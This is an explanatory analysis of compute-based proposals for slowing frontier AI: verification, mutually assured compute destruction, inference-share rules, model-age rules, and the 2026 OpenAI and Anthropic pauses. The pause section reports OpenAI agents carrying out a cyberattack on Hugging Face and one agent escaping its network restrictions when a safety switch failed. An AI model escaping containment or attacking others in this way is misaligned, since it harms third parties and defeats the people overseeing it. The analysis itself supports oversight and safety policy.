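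Unlike MIRI, the AI Futures Project wants the world to keep building chips. The co-author points out that verification gets harder as the stock grows. To rule out a secret project with 100,000 chips, inspectors must account for 99 per cent of a world stock of ten million. If the stock grows a hundredfold, they must account for 99.99 per cent.

### Sites that can only run existing models

During the pause in training, a party would keep its chips but use them for other work. The number of chips available for training would fall to zero, the number it owns would stay the same, and its total use of compute could rise. The pause therefore depends on equipment that lets a foreign inspector tell whether chips are training a model or running one.

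*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which devices on a data centre's network cables would record the traffic, and the operator would commit in advance to a record of what its chips had done. Inspectors would pick random samples and repeat the computation on separate machines in a sealed environment. The results should match if the operator had been running the declared model. The evidence could link each pass through the model to the chip that performed it and when it took place.

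Nobody has yet built a complete system of this kind that two rival governments trust. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the necessary technology is one to two years away. The refit would also be easy to reverse, because the owner could remove the devices and immediately use the chips for training again. The other side would notice, but it would get only a warning. Developers could also use old models to generate training data throughout the pause, so a strict pause would have to limit what they may keep from those outputs.

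Plan A also divides inference into classes, each with its own cap. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, reports that at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could serve consumers under a guarantee that the operator stores nothing they write. That is about 6 per cent of what OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025. A further 100 million could operate with a weaker guarantee, and 100 billion with none. The critic objects that governments could read almost everything people do with AI. One of the scenario's authors replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share were private. A counting rule based on these classes would have the same weakness as one based on the pause itself, because an operator can move a chip between classes by changing only its software.

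### Accumulated compute and a faster restart

The growing stock of chips would become dangerous if the agreement failed. Plan A calls it "dry tinder" and warns of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly produce much more capable successors. Any chip that the agreement had kept out of that research would be available for it as soon as the agreement ended.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates the effect from the project's own assumptions. The world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and the start of 2033, and about a hundredfold again by 2040. Each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so if compute has grown by a factor k, the speed-up S is

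$$S = 5^{\log_{10} k}$$

This gives a speed-up of 25 for k = 100 and 625 for k = 10,000. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. By the same formula, the invented party's 20 per cent increase gives a speed-up of only 1.14, which would shorten a year to about ten and a half months.

The larger numbers, such as a year's progress in a day, are hard to believe because some steps in research take a fixed time, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. If an experiment needs a week to give a result, more chips allow more experiments in that week but don't produce the result any sooner. Even a tenfold speed-up would still be dangerous, though, because it would leave governments little time to react.

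Unused algorithms can accumulate too, and a count of chips would not include them. Under Plan A, researchers may study new algorithms but must publish them, and governments decide which are too dangerous to use. Forethought notes that a country leaving the agreement could adopt all the forbidden algorithms at once.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains why the plan still favours more chips. The plan is for AI to improve somewhat during the slowdown, so that better models can help with safety research. Better algorithms would leak to secret projects, whereas inspectors can monitor and guard chips. Extra compute also lets developers use safer but less efficient methods, such as models that reason in readable text. The co-author guesses that ten years of Plan A, if executed well, would give a 95 per cent chance of a great future, compared with 50 per cent for ten years of harsh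 compute caps with no exception for safety research, and 20 per cent for no slowdown.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

To guard against a restart, the plan would ensure that the new chips didn't outlast the agreement. Its name for this is mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side would wreck its own sites as it left so that the other could not seize them. According to Forethought, the chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes these controls as kill switches for the compute that countries add after the deal begins.

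Each side would keep an agreed reserve of chips in "cold storage", out of the other's reach, to use if the deal collapsed. The arms treaties did not limit stored warheads, but this reserve would act as a limit because it fixes how much hardware each side has left once the rest is gone. Forethought divides the reserve as 80 per cent for the United States, 8 per cent for China and 12 per cent for everyone else, the same as before the deal. By 2040 their shares of all compute would be 35, 20 and 45 per cent. If the reserve were the size of the world's stock in 2030, it would be about a ten-thousandth of the total in 2040, so Plan A would cut hardware enormously only if it failed.

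An agreement would have to define the reserve by performance rather than by number of chips. A party that secretly replaced its stored H100s with the same number of B200s would have 2.27 times the 16-bit compute. Even a fixed reserve wouldn't restore the balance of 2030, because all sides would by then know ten more years of published algorithms. Forethought worries that this would leave China much closer to the United States than it is today.

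Forethought also doubts that the threat would work. A country that broke the agreement in secret might finish an intelligence explosion, or copy its models elsewhere, before anyone noticed. Destruction could come too late if the country had prepared to defend its sites or had disabled the kill switches. Placing data centres within a rival's reach would not work with a third power, because Europe's could not all be within reach of both rivals, and each rival would have to rely on the other to destroy some of them.

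Forethought's main worry is that governments would choose not to carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation deters a nuclear attack, but here it would deter China from destroying American data centres after an American breach, because China would lose its own. China's compute would also fall from slightly more than half of America's to a tenth. To prevent rapid rebuilding, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and much of their automated industry. As one possible fix, Forethought mentions letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval.

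*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises nearly the opposite worry, that a government might trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI risk, as China might if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but experts disagree about whether a training method is too dangerous, and the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes short of destruction. In the scenario, the two presidents shout at each other and bargain. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and thought even the loose version a significant improvement on the status quo. That may be so, but automatic bombing would be reckless while nobody can define a breach clearly enough for a machine to recognise it.

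Forethought leans towards the reverse plan, in which governments stop building chips and factories and let software improve slowly. Its best argument is that this is easier to undo. A world with few chips can build more if needed, while a world with many would have to destroy enormously valuable property. The drawbacks are that algorithms leak and improving models through software is probably less safe. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post also favours heavy restrictions on the supply of chips and thinks that in many cases these alone could gain 15 to 30 years. A freeze on hardware at least makes a count of chips informative, whereas under Plan A the count could rise ten-thousandfold without anyone breaking the agreement.

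The agreement might well not last. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites AI 2040's own estimates of a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, and a 3 to 15 per cent chance that anything like Plan A happens at all. Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs. For the hardware rules, roughly even odds of failure mean that the chips each side could switch on after the agreement fails matter about as much as the chips it runs while the agreement holds.

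### Which hardware states an outsider can confirm

Inspectors could confirm some of these quantities today if governments let them in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that they visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. A more technical option is a mechanism on the chip that remotely proves where the chip is.

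| State of the chips | What an outsider can confirm | What remains a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| New from the factory | The number made, with auditors in the factories | Output of any secret factory |
| Installed at a declared site | The number, by inspection and cameras | Little |
| Running or idle | Total power use, with meters | How much useful work the chips do |
| Running a model or training one | Very little until new equipment is ready | Nearly all of it |
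| In a declared store | The number, with seals and cameras | Little |
| In an undeclared store | Gaps in sales records | Whether the store exists |
| Rented abroad | The chips, if the host country allows inspections | Who uses them and for what |
| On order | Contracts, if the supplier shares them | Cancelled or informal orders |

Chips in an undeclared store are the hardest to find, because they use no power and give off no heat. In the invented example, satellite images might show that the main site had become less active, but not whether the missing 40,000 chips had been scrapped, moved to another country or stored in a nearby warehouse.

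Without access, outsiders see much less. Epoch AI estimates that its database of chip clusters covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total computing power in early 2025, and about 2 per cent of the Nvidia chips designed for China. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of construction sites, including one in Memphis, with company announcements and finds inconsistencies. Intelligence agencies can learn more, but not everything. Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) relays a US official's claim that DeepSeek trained its V4 model on Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips and has a data centre full of them in Inner Mongolia. The United States believed it knew where the chips were but was unsure how DeepSeek had obtained them.

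A complete count is most likely for newly made chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that governments already control the factories that make restricted medicines, and that chip factories are fewer and owned by bigger companies. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre to test the remaining technology, and asks intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring compute without the other side's cooperation.

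A hardware commitment should therefore cover the whole stock. It could count each chip, whether running, idle, stored or rented out, from the day it leaves the factory until inspectors see its owner destroy it. The parties would count chips rented from others separately, and would report orders in advance but count them only on delivery. They would also report chips in use and hours worked, to show current activity. Under such a rule, the invented party could not reach a 40 per cent cut by putting chips in storage. It would have to reduce its stock from 120,000 chips to 60,000, by destroying the other 60,000 or selling them to a buyer whose own count would then rise.

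## Limits on shares of compute: the 70 per cent inference proposal

A government could also let companies keep all their chips but limit the share of computing power they use to build better models. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed such a rule for American companies. Each frontier developer would have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to run models for outside customers, and at least 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5 per cent for capabilities research, meaning the training, experiments and internal use of AI that make models more capable.

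The project, which also wrote Plan A, put the proposal together in about a week and calls it tentative. Raising the minimum share for customers to 100 per cent would pause training completely, because developers would have to leave any chips not serving customers idle. The project recommends such a pause only as a stopgap until companies can resume training under other rules.

Even the 70 per cent version would be a large change. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development that year and $2.7 billion on compute for inference, which is about 40 per cent of the total. These figures come from press reports near the end of the year. Under the proposal, Anthropic would have had to cut research of all kinds from 60 per cent of its compute to 30 per cent, and most of the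 remaining research would have been published safety work. The company could have earned money from the compute it took away from research, so the rule is cheaper than switching chips off.

The Institute for Progress has suggested a conditional version that would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. Incentives to move compute and staff towards inference, new applications or safety would apply to a company only once it crossed a threshold.

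### Slower progress, mostly in the early stages

The AI Futures Project's modelling assumes that its shares begin once companies reach "Automated Coder". It defines this as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. Team members' median estimates for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030.

Safety research can also make models more capable, and the project treats this leakage as equivalent to spending another 5 per cent of compute on capabilities research. That brings the effective total to 10 per cent, the same as if at least 90 per cent of compute had to serve customers and none was set aside for safety. This assumes that only a fifth of the safety compute ends up advancing capabilities. If half of it did, the effective total would be 17.5 per cent, and if all of it did, 30 per cent.

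Under these assumptions, the project finds that fixed shares gain time, but mostly at relatively low levels of capability. It would prefer to gain that time later, when the risks are higher and more capable AI systems could help with safety research. Fixed shares that start before the Automated Coder milestone would mainly delay reaching it and would slow later progress less.

The project therefore prefers a long-term rule that limits risk instead of compute. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, for instance 1 per cent a month. A company using safer methods could move faster, and one that caught its models misbehaving would have a reason to withdraw them. The project concedes that companies would pressure the assessors and that a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company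 it disliked. A compute-share rule applies equally to every frontier company, and a breach is easier to prove.

### Which inference counts as external

If a developer hired an outside company to run its model on a million programming problems and bought back the best answers, the work would look like service to a customer but would be part of the developer's own training. The same would be true if the developer trained on logs of its customers' conversations. The project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, and not to train on customer data or any other data they retain from serving customers.

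The first ban covers only buying such data, so it leaves out data that a partner gives away or puts on a public website. Under the proposal, auditors would also check that a company is not training on any external AI-generated data. That would close the gap, but it would be hard to apply to ordinary web pages, since some are now AI-generated. A workable clause might ban training on data that anyone generated with the developer's own models, and on any other AI-generated data obtained by arrangement, whether or not the developer paid for it.

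Both bans cover only data. A customer could use the developer's model to invent a better training method, then sell the method or its company to the developer. That compute would count towards the 70 per cent even though it was used for capabilities research. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover code, methods and trained models as well, and not count compute used by customers that the developer controls or pays to do research.

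External inference also has to mean running models, not renting out chips. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. If rentals counted, two developers could rent each other 70 per cent of their compute, go on training as before, and both report that outside customers used that share.

It's also unclear whether a developer's total should include the compute that cloud companies use to run its models for their own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says that the treatment of this compute may change its estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10 to 25 per cent. Anthropic pays for these chips and records all the revenue. OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent chips at Microsoft, and since April 2026 it has received no share of the revenue from them.

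Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 chips and a cloud partner uses another 250,000 to run the developer's models. If the partner's chips count, the 5 per cent allowance for capabilities research rises from 50,000 chips to 62,500. The 25 per cent minimum for safety research also rises, to 312,500 chips, but the developer has gained capacity for capabilities research without serving any more customers. Epoch AI notes that a developer may be unable to move a partner's chips to research. It would therefore be sensible to count a chip only if the developer could decide to use it for something else.

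A share rule would also need to explicitly exclude the systems that recommend adverts, or a large parent company with an advertising business could use them to fill most of its 70 per cent. Epoch AI tries to leave these systems out of its totals for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, but says the distinction is not clean.

Finally, the share could be measured in chips or in operations performed. If 950,000 chips assigned to customers and safety research are busy 40 per cent of the time, and 50,000 assigned to capabilities research are busy 90 per cent of the time, capabilities research has 5 per cent of the chips but does almost 11 per cent of the computing. A limit on the share of operations would avoid this discrepancy, but the developer would need detailed records.

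### Publication in place of purpose

The project defines safety research without referring to its purpose, because it expects regulators to struggle to judge purpose. An auditor would have the same difficulty under Casper and colleagues' exemption for safety work.

The project would instead require companies to publish the results and code from the safety allocation. It expects this to discourage them from using the allocation to look for better training methods, because a company that found one would pay for all the compute and then have to give the method to its competitors. A company would do better to keep such work within its 5 per cent, where it can stay secret. Auditors would only have to check that the company had published the work, which is much easier than deciding whether an experiment was about safety.

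The drawback is that publication can make the research less relevant. Some of the most useful safety experiments would test the company's newest models with its actual production code, which the company will not want to reveal. If it has to publish everything, it may study older or simplified systems instead, and the findings may not carry over. The project proposes a compromise:

- The minimum starts low, at perhaps 5 per cent of compute, so that little harm follows if all of it goes to capabilities research.
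- Companies publish all results, and all code except for approved exceptions, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.
- Researchers can ask auditors for further redactions, but the auditors see the full records and make sure that the company publishes any progress on capabilities.
- Once the arrangement seems to produce safety research without much capabilities progress, the minimum rises to about 25 per cent.

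During the first stage, a company could use 25 per cent of its compute for capabilities research, rather than 5 per cent, because only 70 per cent would go to customers and 5 per cent to safety. A government that wanted to limit capabilities research to 5 per cent from the start would have to set the customer share at 90 per cent until the safety share rose.

Companies could also meet the minimum by donating compute to safety charities. The project also describes an alternative in which companies set aside compute for safety research without publishing the results. Auditors would verify that the compute was for safety and estimate how much the company's leading models would gain from the findings. This would keep the experiments relevant, but auditors would have to make the judgements that publication was meant to avoid.

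Requiring companies to publish their capabilities research discourages them from doing it for private advantage, but whatever they publish helps everyone build better models, including companies outside the United States. The rule is therefore better at stopping one company from gaining on its rivals than at stopping the whole field from advancing. Publication also doesn't show how much compute an experiment used, so a company could inflate its safety compute total by running wasteful experiments. Auditors would have to compare the published work with the company's own records.

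The AI Futures Project thinks harsh penalties, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify the shares, but it would prefer auditors who work inside the companies with at least an employee's access. Readers commenting on its post pointed out that the evaluation group METR has had such access at Anthropic, but only with the company's consent. A company could withdraw that access as soon as an audit threatened to delay training. One reader suggested copying banking law, which gives examiners a right of entry that a bank cannot refuse. Another disputed the project's claim that the US government could impose these limits today, on the grounds that no federal statute mentions compute allocation.

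### Five per cent of a growing fleet

Research compute can grow even while its share of the total falls, as OpenAI's probably did in 2025. Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and uses 500,000 of them for research. Under the proposal, it could use only 5 per cent of the total, or 50,000, for capabilities research. If its fleet then grew tenfold, the limit would rise to 500,000, as much as it used for all its research before the rule.

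| Fleet (H100-equivalents) | 5% for capabilities | With another 5% of leakage | Share that would keep capabilities research at 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 5% |
| 3,000,000 | 150,000 | 300,000 | 1.7% |
| 10,000,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.5% |

Growth of this size has happened before. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute rose about 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Five per cent of the later figure is about 87,000, or 85 per cent of the company's total compute two years earlier.

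The time that a developer needs to get back to its old level of research is

$$t = \frac{\ln(r/s)}{\ln g}$$

where r is the share it used for research before the rule, s the share the rule allows, and g the factor by which its fleet grows each year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that compute spending is growing 3 times a year at OpenAI and 4 times at Anthropic. If their fleets grew at the same rates, a developer that went from 50 per cent to 5 would recover its old amount of research compute in 2.1 years at the lower rate and 1.7 years at the higher one. Counting the leakage, the times fall to about 18 and 14 months.

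The share still leaves much less compute for capabilities research than a developer's planned growth would. Without the rule, the developer with ten million chips would use five million for research instead of 500,000. The share also makes expansion more expensive, because for every chip added to capabilities research, a developer must have 14 serving customers and five doing safety research. Customer demand may not grow fast enough for that. If it does, research compute grows as quickly as it would have without the share, but from a lower starting point.

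An absolute limit would stop that growth. If each developer could use at most 50,000 H100-equivalents for capabilities research, the allowance would be the same whether its fleet had one million or ten million. The AI Futures Project mentions absolute limits as an option but recommends percentages, which the government would adjust as it measured the models' capabilities. It could measure them with the Epoch Capabilities Index, for instance, which combines scores from many tests. That could work, but the regulator would have to keep cutting the share. To hold research at 50,000 H100-equivalents in a fleet that starts at one million and triples every year, the share would have to fall from 5 per cent to 1.7 per cent after one year and to less than 0.6 per cent after two. If a cut came late, the compute used for research would grow until the cut was made.

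A limit set as a fixed number of chips would also loosen over time, but more slowly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year before. Automated research depends heavily on such work, so a constant 50,000 H100-equivalents could do more research each year even if the researchers' methods did not improve.

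Absolute limits may also be unfair. A single limit for all companies would hardly affect small developers but would severely restrict large ones, while limits based on past use would reward companies that had expanded just before the rule began. A rule could combine absolute limits with shares. The minimum for safety research makes most sense as a share, because it then grows with the company. The rule could cap capabilities research at 5 per cent of a developer's compute or a fixed number of H100-equivalents, whichever is lower. Once a developer reached the fixed number, it would have to use any additional chips for customers or safety research, or leave them idle.

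### Research with nine-month-old models

The project's other quantitative option would restrict which models may help with AI research, rather than how much compute it uses. The project's best guess is that companies should use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. According to R&D World (2026), one tracker put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. At the 2026 pace, nine months is between five and six releases, so researchers would be using a model several versions out of date.

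The rule mainly targets the feedback loop in which each model helps to build the next. The project expects the rule to allow faster progress than limits on compute shares would when capability is low, and slower progress when it is high, which is closer to the pattern the project wants. People who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development also have less reason to object, because if they are right, the rule will have little effect. The project also says the rule would delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

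Under the proposal, AI research may not be "conducted or assisted" by newer models, and auditors decide what counts as assisting. Writing training code and designing experiments clearly count. Generating or grading training data should count too, because otherwise a new model could teach its successor directly. But a very broad definition would treat every new model as assisting in its own reinforcement learning, since it learns from its own attempts. The rule would need an exception for a model's attempts during its own training run, or it would prohibit most post-training.

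Smaller tasks are harder to classify. An engineer might ask the newest model to summarise a research paper or find a fault in the software that schedules training runs. Each request saves a little time, but thousands of them could speed up a laboratory's work. The company's researchers could also use the public version of the model, or hire a contractor who uses it. A strict definition would cover any output from a newer model that enters the code, data or experimental plans for a model under development, regardless of who requested it or which account they used.

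The project would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if companies exploited them. It also suggests combining the rule with the published safety allocation and banning safety research outside that allocation. Auditors could then assume that any other research was capabilities research.

The age of a model is also hard to establish. A reader of the post doubted that a regulator could determine when training ends. Suppose a developer finishes pretraining in January and reinforcement learning in June, then releases a safety update in September. Depending on which date counts, its researchers could start using the model in October, or in March or June of the next year. If age were counted from the end of pretraining, the developer could keep improving the same base for years and use each new version immediately. If every update restarted the nine months,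 the developer would have a reason to delay safety fixes.

One solution would be to date each frozen copy separately. An auditor could record a digital fingerprint of the parameters on the day training stopped, and researchers could use that exact copy nine months later. An updated version would get its own date and not affect the older copy. But researchers would sometimes have to work with a model that has known faults.

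The same reader worried that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on whether the models were behaving as intended. The project expects the public to use new models before a company's researchers do, which should provide some feedback, but the rule doesn't require the company to release anything. The rule also doesn't reduce the compute used for research. A company could run many more copies of an old model, or give it better tools, and get more work out of it than when it was new.

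### Holding back releases while development continues

A release delay, by contrast, keeps a new model from the public but lets the company use it. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, compared such delays with what it called material restrictions, such as limits on compute or automated research. It concluded that a delay "isn't pacing" because companies continue to build and capabilities grow as fast as before.

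Suppose a company starts holding every model back for an extra six months of safety tests. The public may see no progress for the first six months. After that, new models would come out as often as before, but six months later. At one model every 49 days, the company would have three or four more models in internal use that it had not yet released. Its engineers could use the newest of these to develop the next, and its training compute need not fall. The delay might prevent misuse or give others time to prepare, but it would not reduce compute or the capability of the best existing model.

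ChinaTalk mainly asked whether the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down alone. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. They do this partly through distillation, and can also copy methods that American companies have proved, buy the same training materials more cheaply a few months later, or steal secrets. A six-month release delay would deprive them of about six months of new models to learn from, so ChinaTalk expects the gap to stay about the same or widen.

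It predicts that material restrictions would reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Each further step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a large cut in compute slows progress less than one might think. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the 16-fold American advantage in compute should by itself give a lead of about 13 months. If every doubling adds the same amount, each adds a little over three months. A tenfold cut in research compute, such as from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, would then shorten the lead by about 11 months, and a fivefold cut, allowing for leakage, would shorten it by between seven and eight.

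This calculation is crude because it applies an estimate for total compute to research alone and ignores how much Chinese companies would slow down with less to copy. Either cut would still more than erase the present lead if Chinese progress continued unchanged. The AI Futures Project similarly estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, and proposes that the United States could speed up again if China came close.

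ChinaTalk notes that a government could combine release delays with material restrictions. The delay itself would slow development only if it ran from the end of training and barred the company's own researchers, as well as its customers, from using the model.

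## The pauses of 2026: what OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced four pauses in their own work. No law required them, and each company set its own terms. Unlike the release delays that ChinaTalk criticised, all four delayed some development, not only the release of finished models.

OpenAI's first pause followed a July cyberattack by its own agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported the pause on 18 August as a safety measure. Anthropic described its own pause on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had paused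 its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks, for several weeks. It had also halted external cybersecurity evaluations.

| Announcement | What stopped | What the terms left free | Length | Baseline | Who decided the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Deployment-focused reinforcement learning, and one large planned run | Other training | Two weeks; until 28 August for the large run | Work under way, and a planned run | OpenAI |
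| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments | Other environments and other training | Several weeks | Work under way | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | Less capable models, and possibly pretraining | 11 days, to 1 October | Work under way | OpenAI, after its own tests |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research and work on existing models | At least six weeks, to January | A planned start in November | Anthropic |

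Both of the August terms depend on a label that the company applies itself. A chip performs the same operations whether a run is "deployment-focused" or a research project, so a developer could move the same tasks into a research run without breaking its commitment. The "higher-risk" label has the same weakness if the developer decides which environments it covers. There is no sign that either company used this loophole. A pause that named the runs or models it covered, instead of their purpose, would close it.

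### OpenAI's 11 days in September

On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to look for information offline got past the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. An automatic safety switch failed, and staff shut the test down by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI stopped that training run and then decided to pause all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. It would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own system again to look for others.

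It is unclear from this wording whether pretraining stopped. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, all training of the most capable models stopped. If it applies to all three activities, pretraining could continue, because a model learning to predict text doesn't use tools. OpenAI's notice of the restart fits the second reading better. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the notice as saying that the company "resumed reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" on 1 October, with no mention of pretraining. But The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises a 30 November essay in which OpenAI described the episode simply as a pause in training and evaluation.

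The wider halt may also have lasted less than eleven days. Eleven days before 1 October is 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the affected run, and it decided on the wider halt after that.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training had resumed 22 days earlier, and the public had no reason to think so until the announcement. That wait was twice as long as the halt.

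OpenAI published some evidence that it had met its conditions. It let teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws that allowed them to reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before it resumed training. But nobody outside OpenAI appears to have approved the restart. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, and in October they said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for those.

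The September halt was a small reduction in compute. It lasted eleven days, or 3 per cent of a year, and a developer can make up the lost time by running more chips later. However, OpenAI said that it would not resume training the model involved in the incident, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026).

### Six weeks from an unpublished date

Anthropic's November delay is harder to measure because the pretraining it postponed had not begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, but he does want the leading companies to slow down. He writes that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to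 January", in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The main purposes were to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He says no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

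Moving the start from November to January could mean a delay of anywhere from 32 days (30 November to 1 January) to 91 days (1 November to 31 January). If the delay is exactly six weeks, the original date was 20 November or later. A more serious difficulty is that nobody can observe when the run would have started under the original plan. Large training runs often start late for ordinary reasons, such as missing chips or unfinished data. If Anthropic's run would have slipped to mid-December anyway, the safety decision accounts for only part of the delay.

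In a note to the essay, Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which he says will offset part of the delay but by no means all of it (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). "Smaller-scale" could include a lot of work. If Anthropic resembles the companies that Denain and Wu studied, where final training runs were a minority of research spending, the work it continued accounted for more spending than the work it put off.

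A delay doesn't require a company to switch off any chips either. In six weeks, 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed perform about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the company can use all of that compute for post-training, experiments or serving customers. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would spend the six weeks on their post-training, as it would have done anyway. Amodei's description of the delay is compatible with that.

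A training run that starts late can also make up part of the delay by using a faster cluster. If Anthropic's largest cluster grew as fast as its spending on compute, fourfold a year, it would be 17 per cent faster after six weeks. A run planned for 90 days would then take 77, recovering 13 of the 42 days of delay.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model puts the median delay to dangerous capabilities at only two to three days, assuming that research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Such models are speculative, but the effect looks modest even if the training delay stopped all progress for six weeks. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic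 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, the other 46 weeks of the year would still bring about as much improvement as 92 weeks at the old pace.

Anthropic's staff transfers may matter more than the six-week delay, because researchers who leave capabilities work for a year slow it down for longer. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. But the transfers don't cut compute, since the remaining capabilities researchers can use the same chips.

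### The share prospectus and the models on sale

Anthropic had disclosed the delay before Amodei's essay appeared on 30 November. On 26 October it filed an S-1, the document a company must submit to US regulators before selling shares to the public. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the filing's risk factors included a recent decision to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its parameters from theft. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November.

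The filing is useful evidence because Anthropic described the delay before November began, so it was not inventing a reason for a start it had already missed. The filing doesn't establish how long the delay was, since "more than a month" fits almost any date in the two months that Amodei names.

Anthropic kept releasing new models, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Tech Trenches concludes that everything the company had to sell that quarter arrived on schedule. That is a fair point about revenue, but it doesn't count against the delay, because a model that goes on sale in early November finished its pretraining earlier. The releases do show that customers can get more capable models while pretraining is paused. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused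 the general release of new ones.

### Fourteen days before a model helps to build the next

Anthropic's other measure would apply each time it trains a model that advances the frontier. The company will wait 14 days after training ends before using the model for research meant to make later models more capable. マイナビニュース's *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the company may use the model for security and safety research during that time if it has found the model safe for internal use. Amodei presents the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, and he has said the wait may become longer.

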